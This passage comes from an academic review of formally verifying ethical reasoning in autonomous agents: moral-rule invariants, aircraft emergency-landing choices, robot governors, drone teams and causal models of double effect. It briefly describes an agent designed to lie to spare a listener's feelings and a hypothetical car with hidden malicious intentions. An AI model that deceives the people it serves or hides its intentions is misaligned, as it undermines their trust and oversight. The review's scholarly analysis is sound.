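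If the true reason is r1, the intersection is empty, so C may answer r2 or r4. If the true reason is r2, the intersection contains only r2, so C must say that it is ill. For B, the harmless answers are r1, r2 and r3, and the same steps apply. Mermet and Simon print the results for A, and the results for B follow from the same formulas:

| True reason | Permitted answers to A | Permitted answers to B |
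|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2, r4 | r1 |
| r2 | r2 | r2 |
| r3 | r2, r4 | r3 |
| r4 | r4 | r1, r2, r3 |

An agent that meets these conditions lies to a listener exactly when the truth would hurt that listener. Lying is its only way to spare them because C, unlike the householder in Constant's case, cannot refuse to answer. If honesty ranked first, the same transformation would yield $a = t$, and an agent proved correct would tell A about the date with A's wife.

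Surprisingly, the column for B says that if C has damaged B's car, C may falsely tell B that it has a date with A's wife. This could hurt A badly if B repeated it, but the formulas cover only the effect on the person C is talking to. If C really does have the date, C *must* tell B about it. One remedy would be to require that A and B receive the same reason, but the method cannot express this because, as Mermet and Simon acknowledge, it covers only rules that restrict each variable separately. They give another example of a rule it cannot handle: on ice, a car's speed plus half its steering angle must not exceed 40, since a car skids more easily in a sharp turn.

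Mermet and Simon stop at these conditions and don't write a goal tree for C or run a prover on one. The proof would be easy for a simple agent. Suppose C's only action is to give A the true reason if it is r2 or r4, and to give r2 otherwise. If the true reason is r2 or r4, the answer is both harmless and true. Otherwise the answer is still harmless, and the overlap condition requires nothing more. The action therefore preserves the invariant in both cases.

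### Rules that must hold at every moment

A moral rule that sounds reasonable can be too strong as an invariant, particularly when several agents share an environment. In another of Mermet and Simon's examples, an agent controls the traffic light on road 1, which crosses road 2. One moral rule requires light 1 to be orange or red whenever light 2 is green or orange. The other requires light 1 always to be green, because road 1 is a priority road. With the safety rule ranked first, the transformation gives:

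$$\textit{light}_2 \in \{\textit{green}, \textit{orange}\} \rightarrow \textit{light}_1 \in \{\textit{orange}, \textit{red}\}$$

$$\textit{light}_2 \notin \{\textit{green}, \textit{orange}\} \rightarrow \textit{light}_1 = \textit{green}$$

Suppose light 1 is green and light 2 is red. Turning light 2 green first breaks the invariant because both lights are then green. Turning light 1 orange first also breaks it, because light 1 must be green while light 2 is red. The junction can therefore leave this state only through an action that changes both lights at once. If two agents controlled one light each, they would have to leave road 2 on red forever. The invariant also prevents both lights from being red for a moment to let the junction clear.

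GDT4MAS can also handle properties that must hold eventually. The priority rule would be better stated as "light 1 eventually turns green again", but the transformation produces only invariants, so a programmer would have to add such a property separately.

### When a proof fails

In *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents Systems*, Mermet and Simon (2015) prefer theorem proving to model checking for two reasons. First, agents can interleave their actions in so many ways that searching every run soon becomes infeasible. Second, they want first-order logic, in which one formula can cover all the objects of a kind, such as every cell of a grid. Much of the model checking of agents used propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each cell.

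Rafael Bordini and colleagues used model checking to verify two robots that clear garbage on Mars, on five-by-five grids with two pieces of garbage. Mermet and colleagues later specified similar robots as goal trees, and their proof covers a grid of any size with any amount of garbage.

First-order logic, however, is only semi-decidable. If a formula follows from the axioms, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may go on forever, and no time limit is long enough to tell the two cases apart. Failing to prove that C keeps its conditions therefore doesn't show that C breaks them, whereas a model checker's counterexample would. This is tolerable for a developer who wants to deploy only proven agents and can accept rejecting a few good ones. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to show that an agent is unethical.

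A failed proof can still be informative. Mermet and Simon (2019), in *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS*, list three causes: the formula is true but unprovable, the formula is provable but the prover didn't find the proof, or the specification contains an error. They consider an error in the specification by far the most likely, because they design the proof obligations to suit standard proof strategies and unprovable truths seldom come up in real cases.

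Mermet and Simon's example is a producer that turns wheat into flour and puts it on a shelf with room for two pounds. The producer starts only if the shelf holds less than two pounds. It uses up a pound of wheat, then puts down a pound of flour. The theorem prover PVS failed on two of the eighteen proof obligations for the producer and a consumer. In both cases it could not show that the amount on the shelf stayed the same between the producer's two steps, because another agent can use the shelf in the meantime. With two producers, both can start when the shelf holds one pound and leave it with three, which Mermet and Simon reproduced in a simulation. A test with a single producer would not have revealed this problem. Once they locked the shelf while a producer was at work, PVS proved all the obligations.

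If nobody can prove an obligation or find an error, model checking is still an option. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) describes how software can turn a goal tree into an automaton that a model checker can search.

### More rules, and the values behind them

As Mermet and Simon acknowledge, the 2016 method is also limited to two moral rules at a time and does not represent the values behind them.

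Bonnet and colleagues say that software can extend the transformation to any number of rules, and that the long formulas become much simpler once the details of a case are filled in. But they write it out only for two rules, and it can fail even then. A rule may have several clauses, and the overlap condition compares the two rules' clauses pair by pair. Suppose the higher rule allows r2 and r4, and two clauses of the lower rule apply at once, one allowing r1 and r2 and the other r1 and r4. The overlap condition then requires r2 for the first clause and r4 for the second. No answer meets both requirements, although r2 and r4 each satisfy the higher rule, so a prover would reject an agent that had done nothing wrong. The same clash could arise between three separate rules, so an extension would need to take the lower rules in order and drop any that can no longer be met.

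Bonnet and colleagues represent values by attaching one to each moral rule. In the meeting example, not hurting people falls under respect and telling the truth under honesty. The ethical rule now ranks the values, again depending on the circumstances, and software derives the ranking of the moral rules from that ranking. The rest of the transformation and the table of permitted answers stay the same. A designer who adds another rule about honesty therefore need not decide how it compares with every rule about respect. Bonnet and colleagues take the ranking of values as given and require it to be complete, so two values can never be equally important or impossible to compare.

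Bonnet and colleagues also assume that rules with the same value don't conflict, though they say this still needs checking. The assumption seems doubtful. Caution is a reason for a car to drive at no more than 30 km/h on ice, but also a reason not to drive so slowly on a motorway that faster cars might hit it from behind. These rules can conflict on an icy motorway, and ranking caution above respect doesn't settle which one the car should follow. For such cases, they suggest also ranking the rules that share a value.

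## Model checking an aircraft's choice of the least unethical plan

Mermet and Simon's car can always obey its highest-ranked rule, because it can always slow down. An uncrewed aircraft short of fuel may have no such option, since every landing site within reach may endanger someone or something. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built Ethan, a prototype for such emergencies. Ethan compares plans by the ethical concerns they violate and picks the least unethical one. They used a model checker to prove that it does so.

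The work was meant to help regulators certify autonomous aircraft. People expect a human pilot to break the Rules of the Air if that is the only way to save a life, and a program would need to do the same without breaking them for no good reason. An earlier design for military drones, by Ronald Arkin and others, vetoed unethical plans, but an aircraft has to come down somewhere even if every plan is bad. In Ethan, an ethical concern is therefore a constraint that the agent may violate when it has no better plan.

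### After the ordinary plans fail

Ethan extends Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. A programmer writes the agent's ordinary plans in advance, and these follow the Rules of the Air. Dennis and colleagues assume that the ordinary plans are ethical. The ethical reasoning starts only when no ordinary plan applies, or when the agent has tried those that do and still hasn't reached its goal. It then works as follows:

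1. The agent sends an external planner its goal and a list of the concerns that matter in the current situation.
2. The planner returns new plans, each with a list of the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent ranks the plans under its ethical policy and carries out the best one.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and tries the next best.

The planner could also rank the plans, but then the agent would have to reveal its policy, which Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep private.

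### Which way the ranking runs

The general policy has four concerns, which forbid harm to people ($f_1$), harm to animals ($f_2$), damage to the aircraft ($f_3$) and damage to property ($f_4$). Harming people is the most serious violation and damaging property the least.

These concerns are too abstract for choosing a route. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. The designer therefore writes concrete concerns for each phase of flight in the form $E(c, \varphi, i)$, where $c$ is the phase, $\varphi$ is the concern and $i$ is its rank. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

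Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of concerns that plans $p_1$ and $p_2$ violate. Plan $p_1$ is more ethical than $p_2$ if either of these holds:

1. $S_2$ contains a concern with a higher rank than any in $S_1$.
2. At some rank, $p_1$ violates fewer concerns than $p_2$, and $p_2$ matches every violation by $p_1$ at the ranks above it.

If neither $p_1$ nor $p_2$ is more ethical than the other, the plans are equally ethical. To compare them, one starts at the highest rank and works down until the two plans violate different numbers of concerns. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical.

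In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the area to the right.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) |

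The agent turns left, because the worst violation on that route has rank 2. Going straight on would violate only one concern, but that concern is the most serious.

The direction of the ranking is easy to get wrong. The program listing printed for this scenario reverses it, giving 4 to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to the manned one. Under the rule above, an agent with those ranks would drive straight into the manned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write the general policy as $f_4 > f_3 > f_2 > f_1$, where "greater" means *less* serious to violate.

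The rule allows no trade-offs between ranks, so any amount of property damage is better than a risk to one person. It also ignores the degree of a violation. Landing in a field with one walker and landing in a field with a crowd both violate "do not harm people", so they count as equally bad. A remote risk also counts as much as a near certainty, unless the planner leaves the remote risk off the list.

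### Four places to land

Dennis and Fisher describe an emergency landing with four possible sites, using the general policy.

| Site | Violates | When the agent may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | Nothing | Whenever it is available |
| Empty public road | Property ($f_4$) | When there is no empty field |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property ($f_4$) | When there is no empty field |
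| Field with people | People ($f_1$) | When there is nowhere else |

When all four sites are available, the agent lands in the empty field. If the field is unavailable, the road and the power lines rank equally, and the policy doesn't specify which to use. If the road is also unavailable, the agent lands among the power lines. It lands among people only if no other site is left.

The original version of the scenario has no empty field and uses more detailed concerns, which break the tie. Landing on the road violates "do not damage critical infrastructure" (rank 4) and a rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). Landing in the field with power lines violates both of these and also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and damaging the aircraft (rank 1). Both options violate the rank 4 concern, but only the power lines option violates the rank 3 concern, so the road is preferred.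 The danger to people in the third field has rank 5. The choice between the road and the power lines therefore depends on how finely the concerns are divided.

Dennis and Fisher used a model checker to go through the combinations of available sites, and confirmed that the aircraft followed the ranking, landing on the road, for instance, only if there was no empty field. They treat this as a check that the ranking produces the behaviour they wanted. The check is narrow because none of the four sites involves harm to animals or to the aircraft itself. It could not reveal, for example, that the general policy ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. Under that policy, the aircraft should crash through a greenhouse to avoid damaging its own wing. In the runway scenario and the original landing scenario, damage to the aircraft is instead ranked least serious, which seems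 more sensible.

### Searching the program itself

The model checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), is part of the MCAPL software framework, which also contains a toolkit for writing interpreters for agent languages in Java. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how AJPF searches a program. The agent's program runs in its interpreter, which runs on a modified Java virtual machine that can control and retrace the execution. When the agent receives information that could vary, such as whether another aircraft is still approaching, AJPF tries one possibility and follows it until the run ends or reaches a state already explored. It then goes back and tries the next.

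Nobody therefore has to write a separate model of the agent that might differ from its program. The aircraft's surroundings still need a simplified stand-in. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists three ways in which the researchers varied what the agent encountered:

- They gave it unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns, to check that it always made the least unethical choice.
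- They gave it fixed plans with fixed consequences but varied which plans were available, as in the landing scenario.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

The original Ethan paper used the third method for a scenario with an intruder. An unknown aircraft is approaching head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the agent turns right and the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

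| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | $\varphi_1$: the turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | $\varphi_4$: collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | $\varphi_2$: the 500-feet rule (2), $\varphi_3$: collision with objects on the ground (3), $\varphi_4$: collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft and adds two further violations.

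Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. The ones for $\varphi_3$ and $\varphi_4$ are:

$$\Box(B\,\textit{concern}(\varphi_3) \rightarrow B\,\textit{others\_violate}([\varphi_3, \varphi_4]))$$

$$\Box(B\,\textit{concern}(\varphi_4) \rightarrow B\,\textit{others\_violate}([\varphi_4]))$$

$B$ means "the agent believes". The first formula means that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates $\varphi_3$, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates $\varphi_3$ or $\varphi_4$. Together, the four properties show that the agent violates a concern only if every remaining alternative violates one at least as serious. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property on a desktop computer.

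"At least as serious" is slightly weaker than "worse". If the agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn failed, all four properties would still hold because both plans violate $\varphi_4$, even though the landing is less ethical. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

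These formulas refer to the concerns but not to their ranks, so checking a similar property would reveal that the ranks in the runway listing are inverted. If the agent drove straight on, AJPF would return a run in which the agent risked hitting the manned aircraft even though turning left would have avoided that risk.

### Who labels the plans

The main gap in this work is that the agent takes the planner's labels as given. Dennis and colleagues used stand-ins for a general planner, which returned fixed plans with fixed lists of concerns for each scenario. If a real planner labelled a road as empty when there was a cyclist on it, the aircraft could land on the cyclist and every proven property would still hold. The properties would also hold if the planner never suggested the empty field. As with the smart home that would not evacuate, the agent would be reasoning correctly from a faulty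 description of the situation.

Other ethical reasoning systems have the same gap as Ethan. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed several, including one for targeting weapons and one for care robots. They found that the case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an "oracle" that supplied the right information in the right form. They also doubt that one method could supply all the labels. For instance, a simulation can predict a collision but can't establish whether an act threatens someone's autonomy.

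Labels also depend on the context, and Ethan assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one known context at a time. Suppose two contexts overlap, with $\varphi_2$ ranked above $\varphi_1$ in one and $\varphi_3$ ranked above $\varphi_1$ in the other. Neither ranking compares $\varphi_2$ with $\varphi_3$, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates $\varphi_2$ and one that violates $\varphi_3$. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an aircraft in an unfamiliar context could ask a local agent which concrete outcomes would count there as, for example, harming people. The aircraft would then depend on that agent's labels as well as the planner's.

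### Robots that predict consequences

A robot can produce some of the labels itself by simulating what would happen after each action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified a "consequence engine" that does this. For each action, it predicts whether a human or the robot would collide with something or fall into a hole. It keeps the actions that are best for humans, and then, from those, the ones best for the robot.

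AJPF checked the engine separately from any particular environment. It gave the engine four abstract actions and tried every combination of the four possible outcomes for each. The engine selected an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions.

They also placed a robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot first moved to a far corner, as close to its goal as it could safely get, which put the hole between it and the second human. The engine considers only one action at a time, so it could not take into account that this move would leave the robot unable to help. An agent can therefore choose the least unethical action available at every step and still let people come to harm that a better first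 move might have prevented.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put a similar governor on a physical robot. This is the experiment with Asimov's laws as a test code. The governor compares two tasks in this order:

1. It prefers the task that keeps the human farther from danger.
2. If the tasks tie, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to an objective that a human has set.
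3. If they still tie, it prefers the one that keeps the robot farther from danger.
4. As a last resort, it prefers the shorter walk if the human is close to danger, and otherwise the longer wait at the point where it would intercept the human.

Two tasks tie on a law if both satisfy it well enough. In most of the trials, tasks tied on the first law if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger. Without such thresholds, the first law would decide almost every case, because two distances are rarely exactly equal.

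The trials used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human, and an arena with a safe object and a dangerous one. When the governed robot's own goal was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead. When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous object, it obeyed. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way first and carried out its order afterwards. If none of the existing tasks kept the human safe, the governor used a planner to find points where the robot could intercept the "human", so unlike a simple veto, it could add options.

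AJPF then checked the governor's choices under all possible results of the comparisons.

| Tasks | Assumption about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Consistency here means, for instance, that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3. Without this assumption, the model checker AJPF also checked circular rankings, in which no task is best and the robot selects nothing. Real distances can't form such a circle, so the assumption is reasonable, but AJPF did not prove it. Bremner and colleagues support it with informal proofs and suggest that a monitor could check for violations while the robot runs.

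The verification did not cover everything the robot did. When the "human" was in danger, the robot compared five options (the two objects and three interception points), while AJPF never checked more than three. The same pairwise comparisons probably work for five, but that needs a separate argument. AJPF also checked a model that software had extracted from the governor's Python code, so an error in the extraction could have gone unnoticed. It took all predictions as inputs and did not check their accuracy. The robot's simulator assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object, which many people in danger would not do.

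Dennis and Fisher point out that the proof did not validate the laws themselves either. In the obedience trial, the robot walked into danger only because someone had told it to. This is correct under Asimov's ranking, though the robot's owner might disagree. The printed formula for the first law also swaps its two tasks, so read literally it forbids the robot to choose the task that is safer for the human. This is presumably a misprint, because the accompanying explanation gives the right meaning and a correctly working governor would have failed the formula as printed.

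### Humans and drones in one model

In the proofs about Ethan and the governor, other agents appear only as changing information, such as whether the intruder is present or the human is near danger. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes a method for mixed teams that represents each human and drone as an agent with its own states and actions. The method uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. An agent's next state depends on its current state and on what all the agents do at that moment. Another agent represents the shared environment, including wind and visibility.

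In the case study, two teams search a disaster area in the same airspace. The larger model has eleven agents. "Bronze" commanders watch video from the drones and can take manual control of them. "Silver" commanders set tasks, and a planning agent proposes routes.

With a model like this, an engineer can check who is in control and not just whether one agent chose well. Examples include a drone that asks a bronze commander to take over, and a drone whose decision to crash into the team's own equipment might conflict with a silver commander's authority. MCMAS can also check what each agent knows. An agent knows something, in this sense, if it is true in every possible state of the whole system that looks the same to that agent. An engineer could require, for instance, that whenever a commander has manual control of a drone, the drone knows it:

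$$AG(\textit{manual} \rightarrow K_{\textit{drone}}\,\textit{manual})$$

$AG$ means "in every reachable state" and $K_{\textit{drone}}$ means "the drone knows that". A counterexample would show the engineer, step by step, how the commander and the drone could end up with different ideas about who was flying. Ethan's belief operator is weaker than $K$, since beliefs can be false. MCMAS can also search for deadlocks, in which every agent is waiting and none can proceed.

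The ethical part of the method is simpler than Ethan's. Each action has one consequence, and the engineer gives each consequence a whole number as its utility, with negative numbers for harm. Under the utilitarian principle, an action is permissible if no other action has a consequence with higher utility. Under the do-no-harm principle, an action is permissible if its consequence has a utility of zero or more. Suppose a drone above a football match has a few seconds of battery left and can either crash into the stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. Do-no-harm permits neither action, while the utilitarian principle permits whichever has the higher utility, so the engineer in effect makes the decision when assigning the utilities. The paper suggests that engineers consult codes of conduct or safety regulations when choosing these numbers.

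Unlike AJPF with Ethan, MCMAS searches a design rather than the software that would fly the drones. The commanders in the model also behave only as the engineer described them, so a proof about who is in control doesn't cover a commander who is distracted or ignores a request. The model contains many agents, but each utility applies to a single agent's action. If two drones each take a harmless route but the routes cross, the ethical principles permit both moves, so the engineer has to rule out the collision with a separate safety property.

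## The doctrine of double effect in causal models and theorem provers

The programs for aircraft and drones judge a plan by the concerns it violates or by the utility of its result. The doctrine of double effect also depends on how a harm comes about and whether the agent intends it, so a program that applies it needs a model of causes and a record of intentions. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", or HERA, that includes both. The approach goes back to *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016), which joined a logic of agency to Judea Pearl's causal graphs. Bentzen thought that most civilian robots should follow a stricter principle, which lets a robot improve matters for most people only if nobody ends up worse off, and that double effect might suit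 disasters and war.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later rebuilt HERA as Juno, a BDI agent that AJPF can check. The smart home that would not evacuate ran on Juno.

### Causes, aims and utilities

Dennis and Fisher print the model behind the smart home as a tuple $\langle A, B, C, F, I, u, W \rangle$:

- $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning on the lights.
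- $B$ is the set of background facts, such as a fire.
- $C$ is the set of consequences.
- $F$ contains one mechanism for each consequence, a formula that fixes whether it is true. Mechanisms may not run in circles.
- $I$ pairs each action with the consequences the agent intends by it.
- $u$ gives actions, facts and consequences a utility, which is negative for bad ones.
- $W$ is the set of options. An option fixes what the agent does, and the mechanisms then settle everything else.

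A cause, in HERA, is something without which the effect would not have happened. To test whether $x$ causes $y$, the program makes $x$ false by force, disconnects $x$ from its own mechanism, and recalculates the rest. This is an intervention, written $(F,w)_{\neg x}$. Then $x$ is a but-for cause of $y$, written $x \leadsto y$, if both are true in option $w$ and the intervention makes $y$ false:

$$F,w \models x \land y \quad\text{and}\quad (F,w)_{\neg x} \models \neg y$$

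An act $a$ is permissible if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $u(a) \geq 0$ | The act itself is not bad |
| No bad aim | $(a,c) \in I \Rightarrow u(c) \geq 0$ | The agent intends nothing bad |
| Good aim | $\exists c.\ (a,c) \in I \land u(c) > 0$ | The agent intends something good |
| Means | $(x \leadsto y \land u(x) < 0) \Rightarrow u(y) < 0$ | Bad things cause only bad things |
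| Balance | $\sum u(c) > 0$, over all $c$ that are true | The total is positive |

Dennis and Fisher's formula for "no bad aim" has $> 0$, which would also forbid neutral aims. The table uses "greater than or equal to zero", as their explanation and the 2017 original do. Two other conditions changed after 2017. The means condition originally stopped bad things only from causing *good* things, but the formula above also stops them from causing neutral ones. The balance originally covered only what the act causes, but now covers everything that is true afterwards, so if everyone is safe anyway, their safety helps to justify whatever the house does.

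The runaway trolley illustrates the conditions. Lindner and colleagues assign a utility of −1 to one death and −5 to five deaths, and +1 and +5 to the corresponding survivals. A bystander who throws the switch intends the five to survive. If the program intervenes to make the one person's death false, the trolley is still on the side track and the five still survive, so the death is not a means to saving them. The balance of utilities is $5 - 1 = 4$, and the act is permissible.

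The doctrine's conditions forbid a care robot's lie. The robot tells an unmotivated man, Mr. Smith, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, so the total utility is positive. But he would not have exercised without the false belief, so the bad effect causes the good one and the means condition fails.

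### The burning house, option by option

The smart home has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Its mechanisms are:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or there is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, and people's safety has a utility of 10. The model includes no other utilities, so everything else counts as 0. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of an evacuation is that people leave.

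The printed model has no mechanism for danger, but in a talk the year before, Dennis had given one in which a fire causes danger in the house. With that mechanism added, the conditions give these results during a fire.

| Option | Act | No bad aim | Good aim | Means | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights only, at night | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails (−1) |
| Evacuation only, at night | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails (0) |
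| Both, at night | passes | fails | fails | fails | passes (9) |
| Evacuation only, by day | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes (10) |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the house's refusal to the means condition. That condition does fail when the house takes both actions, because without the lights nobody would see, leave or be safe. (For the lights alone, it fails only in the newer version, since the lights cause people to see, which is neutral.) But taking both actions would fail even without the means condition, because the house intends the lights to be on, which the model counts as bad, and intends nothing that the model counts as good. People leaving has no utility of its own, and safety has utility but is not listed as an intention.

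The last row is more surprising because, in the printed model, the house would not evacuate even at noon, when it doesn't need the lights. Dennis and Fisher describe the example as a simplified version of the real one, so the working program may have specified the intentions better. But their explanation can't account for this failure.

The slides from Dennis's talk have a different problem because they assign a utility of −1 to people leaving the house. If the house intends people to leave, it therefore intends something bad, and their leaving is also a bad means to their safety. In the Juno case study, Dennis and colleagues avoid this by setting the utility of leaving to 0 whenever there is a fire.

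When no option is permissible, Juno defaults to "do nothing" without judging that action. Dennis and colleagues point out that Juno therefore never performs any other action without its ethical reasoner's approval. This guarantee would still hold if a house did nothing to help its residents in a fire.

### Moving the cost off the path to the exit

To make the repair that Dennis and Fisher favour, a designer would add a consequence "electricity used", with the mechanism "the lights are on" and a utility of −1, and set the utility of the lights to 0. If the program then makes "electricity used" false by intervention, people can still see and leave, so using electricity is no longer a means. The house no longer intends anything bad, but it still intends nothing good, so the repair alone would not get anyone out.

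Juno already has a way to fix the intentions. Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble listing the goals of each action, so they let users list goals for the whole system. An action then has one of these goals if it is a but-for cause of it. They developed this method for a different reasoner, based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means, but it would also work here. If safety is the system's only goal, the lights and the evacuation both have safety as a goal during a fire at night. With these intentions and the repair, the combined option passes all five conditions, with a balance of 9. Without the repair, only the means condition fails, so Dennis and Fisher's diagnosis is right for a model with sensible intentions.

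This way of inferring goals treats every listed goal that an act brings about as intended, so it cannot represent a benefit that the agent merely foresaw.

The repair also depends on how the designer draws the causal chain. A lamp needs power to shine, so a designer could put the electricity before the light. The cost of the electricity would then be a means again, although the house would behave the same way. Some harms are means however the chain is drawn. If the only way out were through a locked window, the house would have to break the glass, and the broken glass would be a means of escape rather than a side effect.

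The formula treats the smart home like the lying robot because in both cases something worth −1 leads to something worth much more. Many people would object to deceiving Mr. Smith for his own good, but hardly anyone would object to using electricity to save a family. The doctrine's ban on bad means concerns harms and wrongs, whereas the program applies it to anything with a negative number. A more general repair would be to mark some negative consequences as neither harms nor wrongs, so that they count in the balance but not under the means condition. Deciding which consequences to mark would be partly a moral decision.

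The formal definition also allows only one action per option, even though Dennis and Fisher let the house both turn on the lights and evacuate. If the house had to turn on the lights first and evacuate afterwards, it would judge turning on the lights by itself, find a balance of −1 and stop. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extend such principles from single acts to whole plans, which would let the evacuation count in favour of turning on the lights.

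### Intentions as formulas

HERA represents an intention as an entry in a list. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) instead formalizes the doctrine in a logic that can express what agents intend, know, believe and ought to do. This logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has two layers. The lower layer, the event calculus, describes how events change what is true in the world, such as whether a person is dead. The upper layer adds operators such as $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\varphi)$, which means that agent $a$ intends $\varphi$ at time $t$, and $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\varphi)$, which means that $a$ ought to bring about $\varphi$ in situation $\sigma$.

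They illustrate the need for such operators with a murder case. Moe owns the knife. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", and the detective would both know and not know that Moe did it. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each formula about knowledge or intention with a single indivisible symbol before passing the problem to an ordinary prover.

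The conditions for complying with the doctrine resemble HERA's, with two main differences. The act must not be forbidden, whereas HERA requires that the act's own utility is not negative. The act's net utility up to a chosen time horizon must also exceed a threshold $\gamma$ rather than zero.

A further clause would require the agent to prefer not facing the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it out of the formal version because it involves harder reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

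Their test for a means works by deletion. Let $\Gamma$ be everything the program knows about the case, and let $\Gamma_{-f}$ be what remains after deleting every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in $f$. A state $f$ is a means to a later state $g$ if both occur and

$$\Gamma_{-f} \vdash \neg \textit{Holds}(g, t_2)$$

In other words, $g$ would not hold at time $t_2$ if the people and things in $f$ were not there.

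They tried it on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill P3. In the other, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill P3. When the program deletes P3 from the switching case, the trolley still changes tracks and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect. When it deletes P3 from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley, so P3's death is a means.

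| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Test for bad means | Passes, 0.49 s | Fails, 0.055 s |

The prover took another 0.57 seconds to check the clauses on prohibition and intention for both cases together. Pushing fails only because it uses a bad means. The other results are the same for both acts, since each saves two people and kills one, and the threshold was 0.5.

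The prover also derives the agent's intention rather than reading it from a list. The researchers state that the agent ought to save P1 and P2, that it believes this, and that it knows which situation it is in. The prover then uses an inference rule to conclude that the agent intends to save them. The researchers chose this setup because people in psychological experiments also hear that the goal is to save the pair. However, the agent's good intention then follows directly from a duty the researchers wrote down.

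The clause against bad intentions requires only that nobody can *prove* that the agent intends a bad effect, so an act can satisfy it if the description leaves out a malicious intention. In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two self-driving cars must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify compliance for a system whose intentions are hidden, and that asking the system about its intentions only helps if it answers honestly.

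### A death that causes nothing

In HERA, the designer decides how finely to divide an action's consequences, and this choice can change the verdict. Suppose a designer models the push with two separate consequences, P3's body blocking the track and P3's death. If the program makes only the death false, the body still blocks the track and the two people still survive. HERA therefore treats the death as a side effect and permits the push. The deletion test avoids this problem because it removes P3 altogether, however the designer divides what happens to P3.

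HERA gives an answer like this in one of its published examples. A boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits this, and explain that throwing the man overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would otherwise drown with everyone else. This is odd, because a man thrown into the sea surely dies from being thrown. But correcting it would not change the verdict. The death would count in the balance, which would still be positive ($3 - 1 = 2$). The death would still not be a means, since in the model throwing the man overboard keeps the boat afloat whether or not he dies.

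Deletion also has faults, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect". They note that the test becomes hard to interpret when the same object appears in both states. Deletion can also remove too much. Suppose the switch has a lock and P3 owns the only key, which the agent has borrowed. Deleting every formula that mentions P3 would delete the fact that P3's key opens the lock. The trolley would then kill P1 and P2, so the program would classify P3's death as a means to saving them, even though saving them required only P3's key.

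### Two polluters

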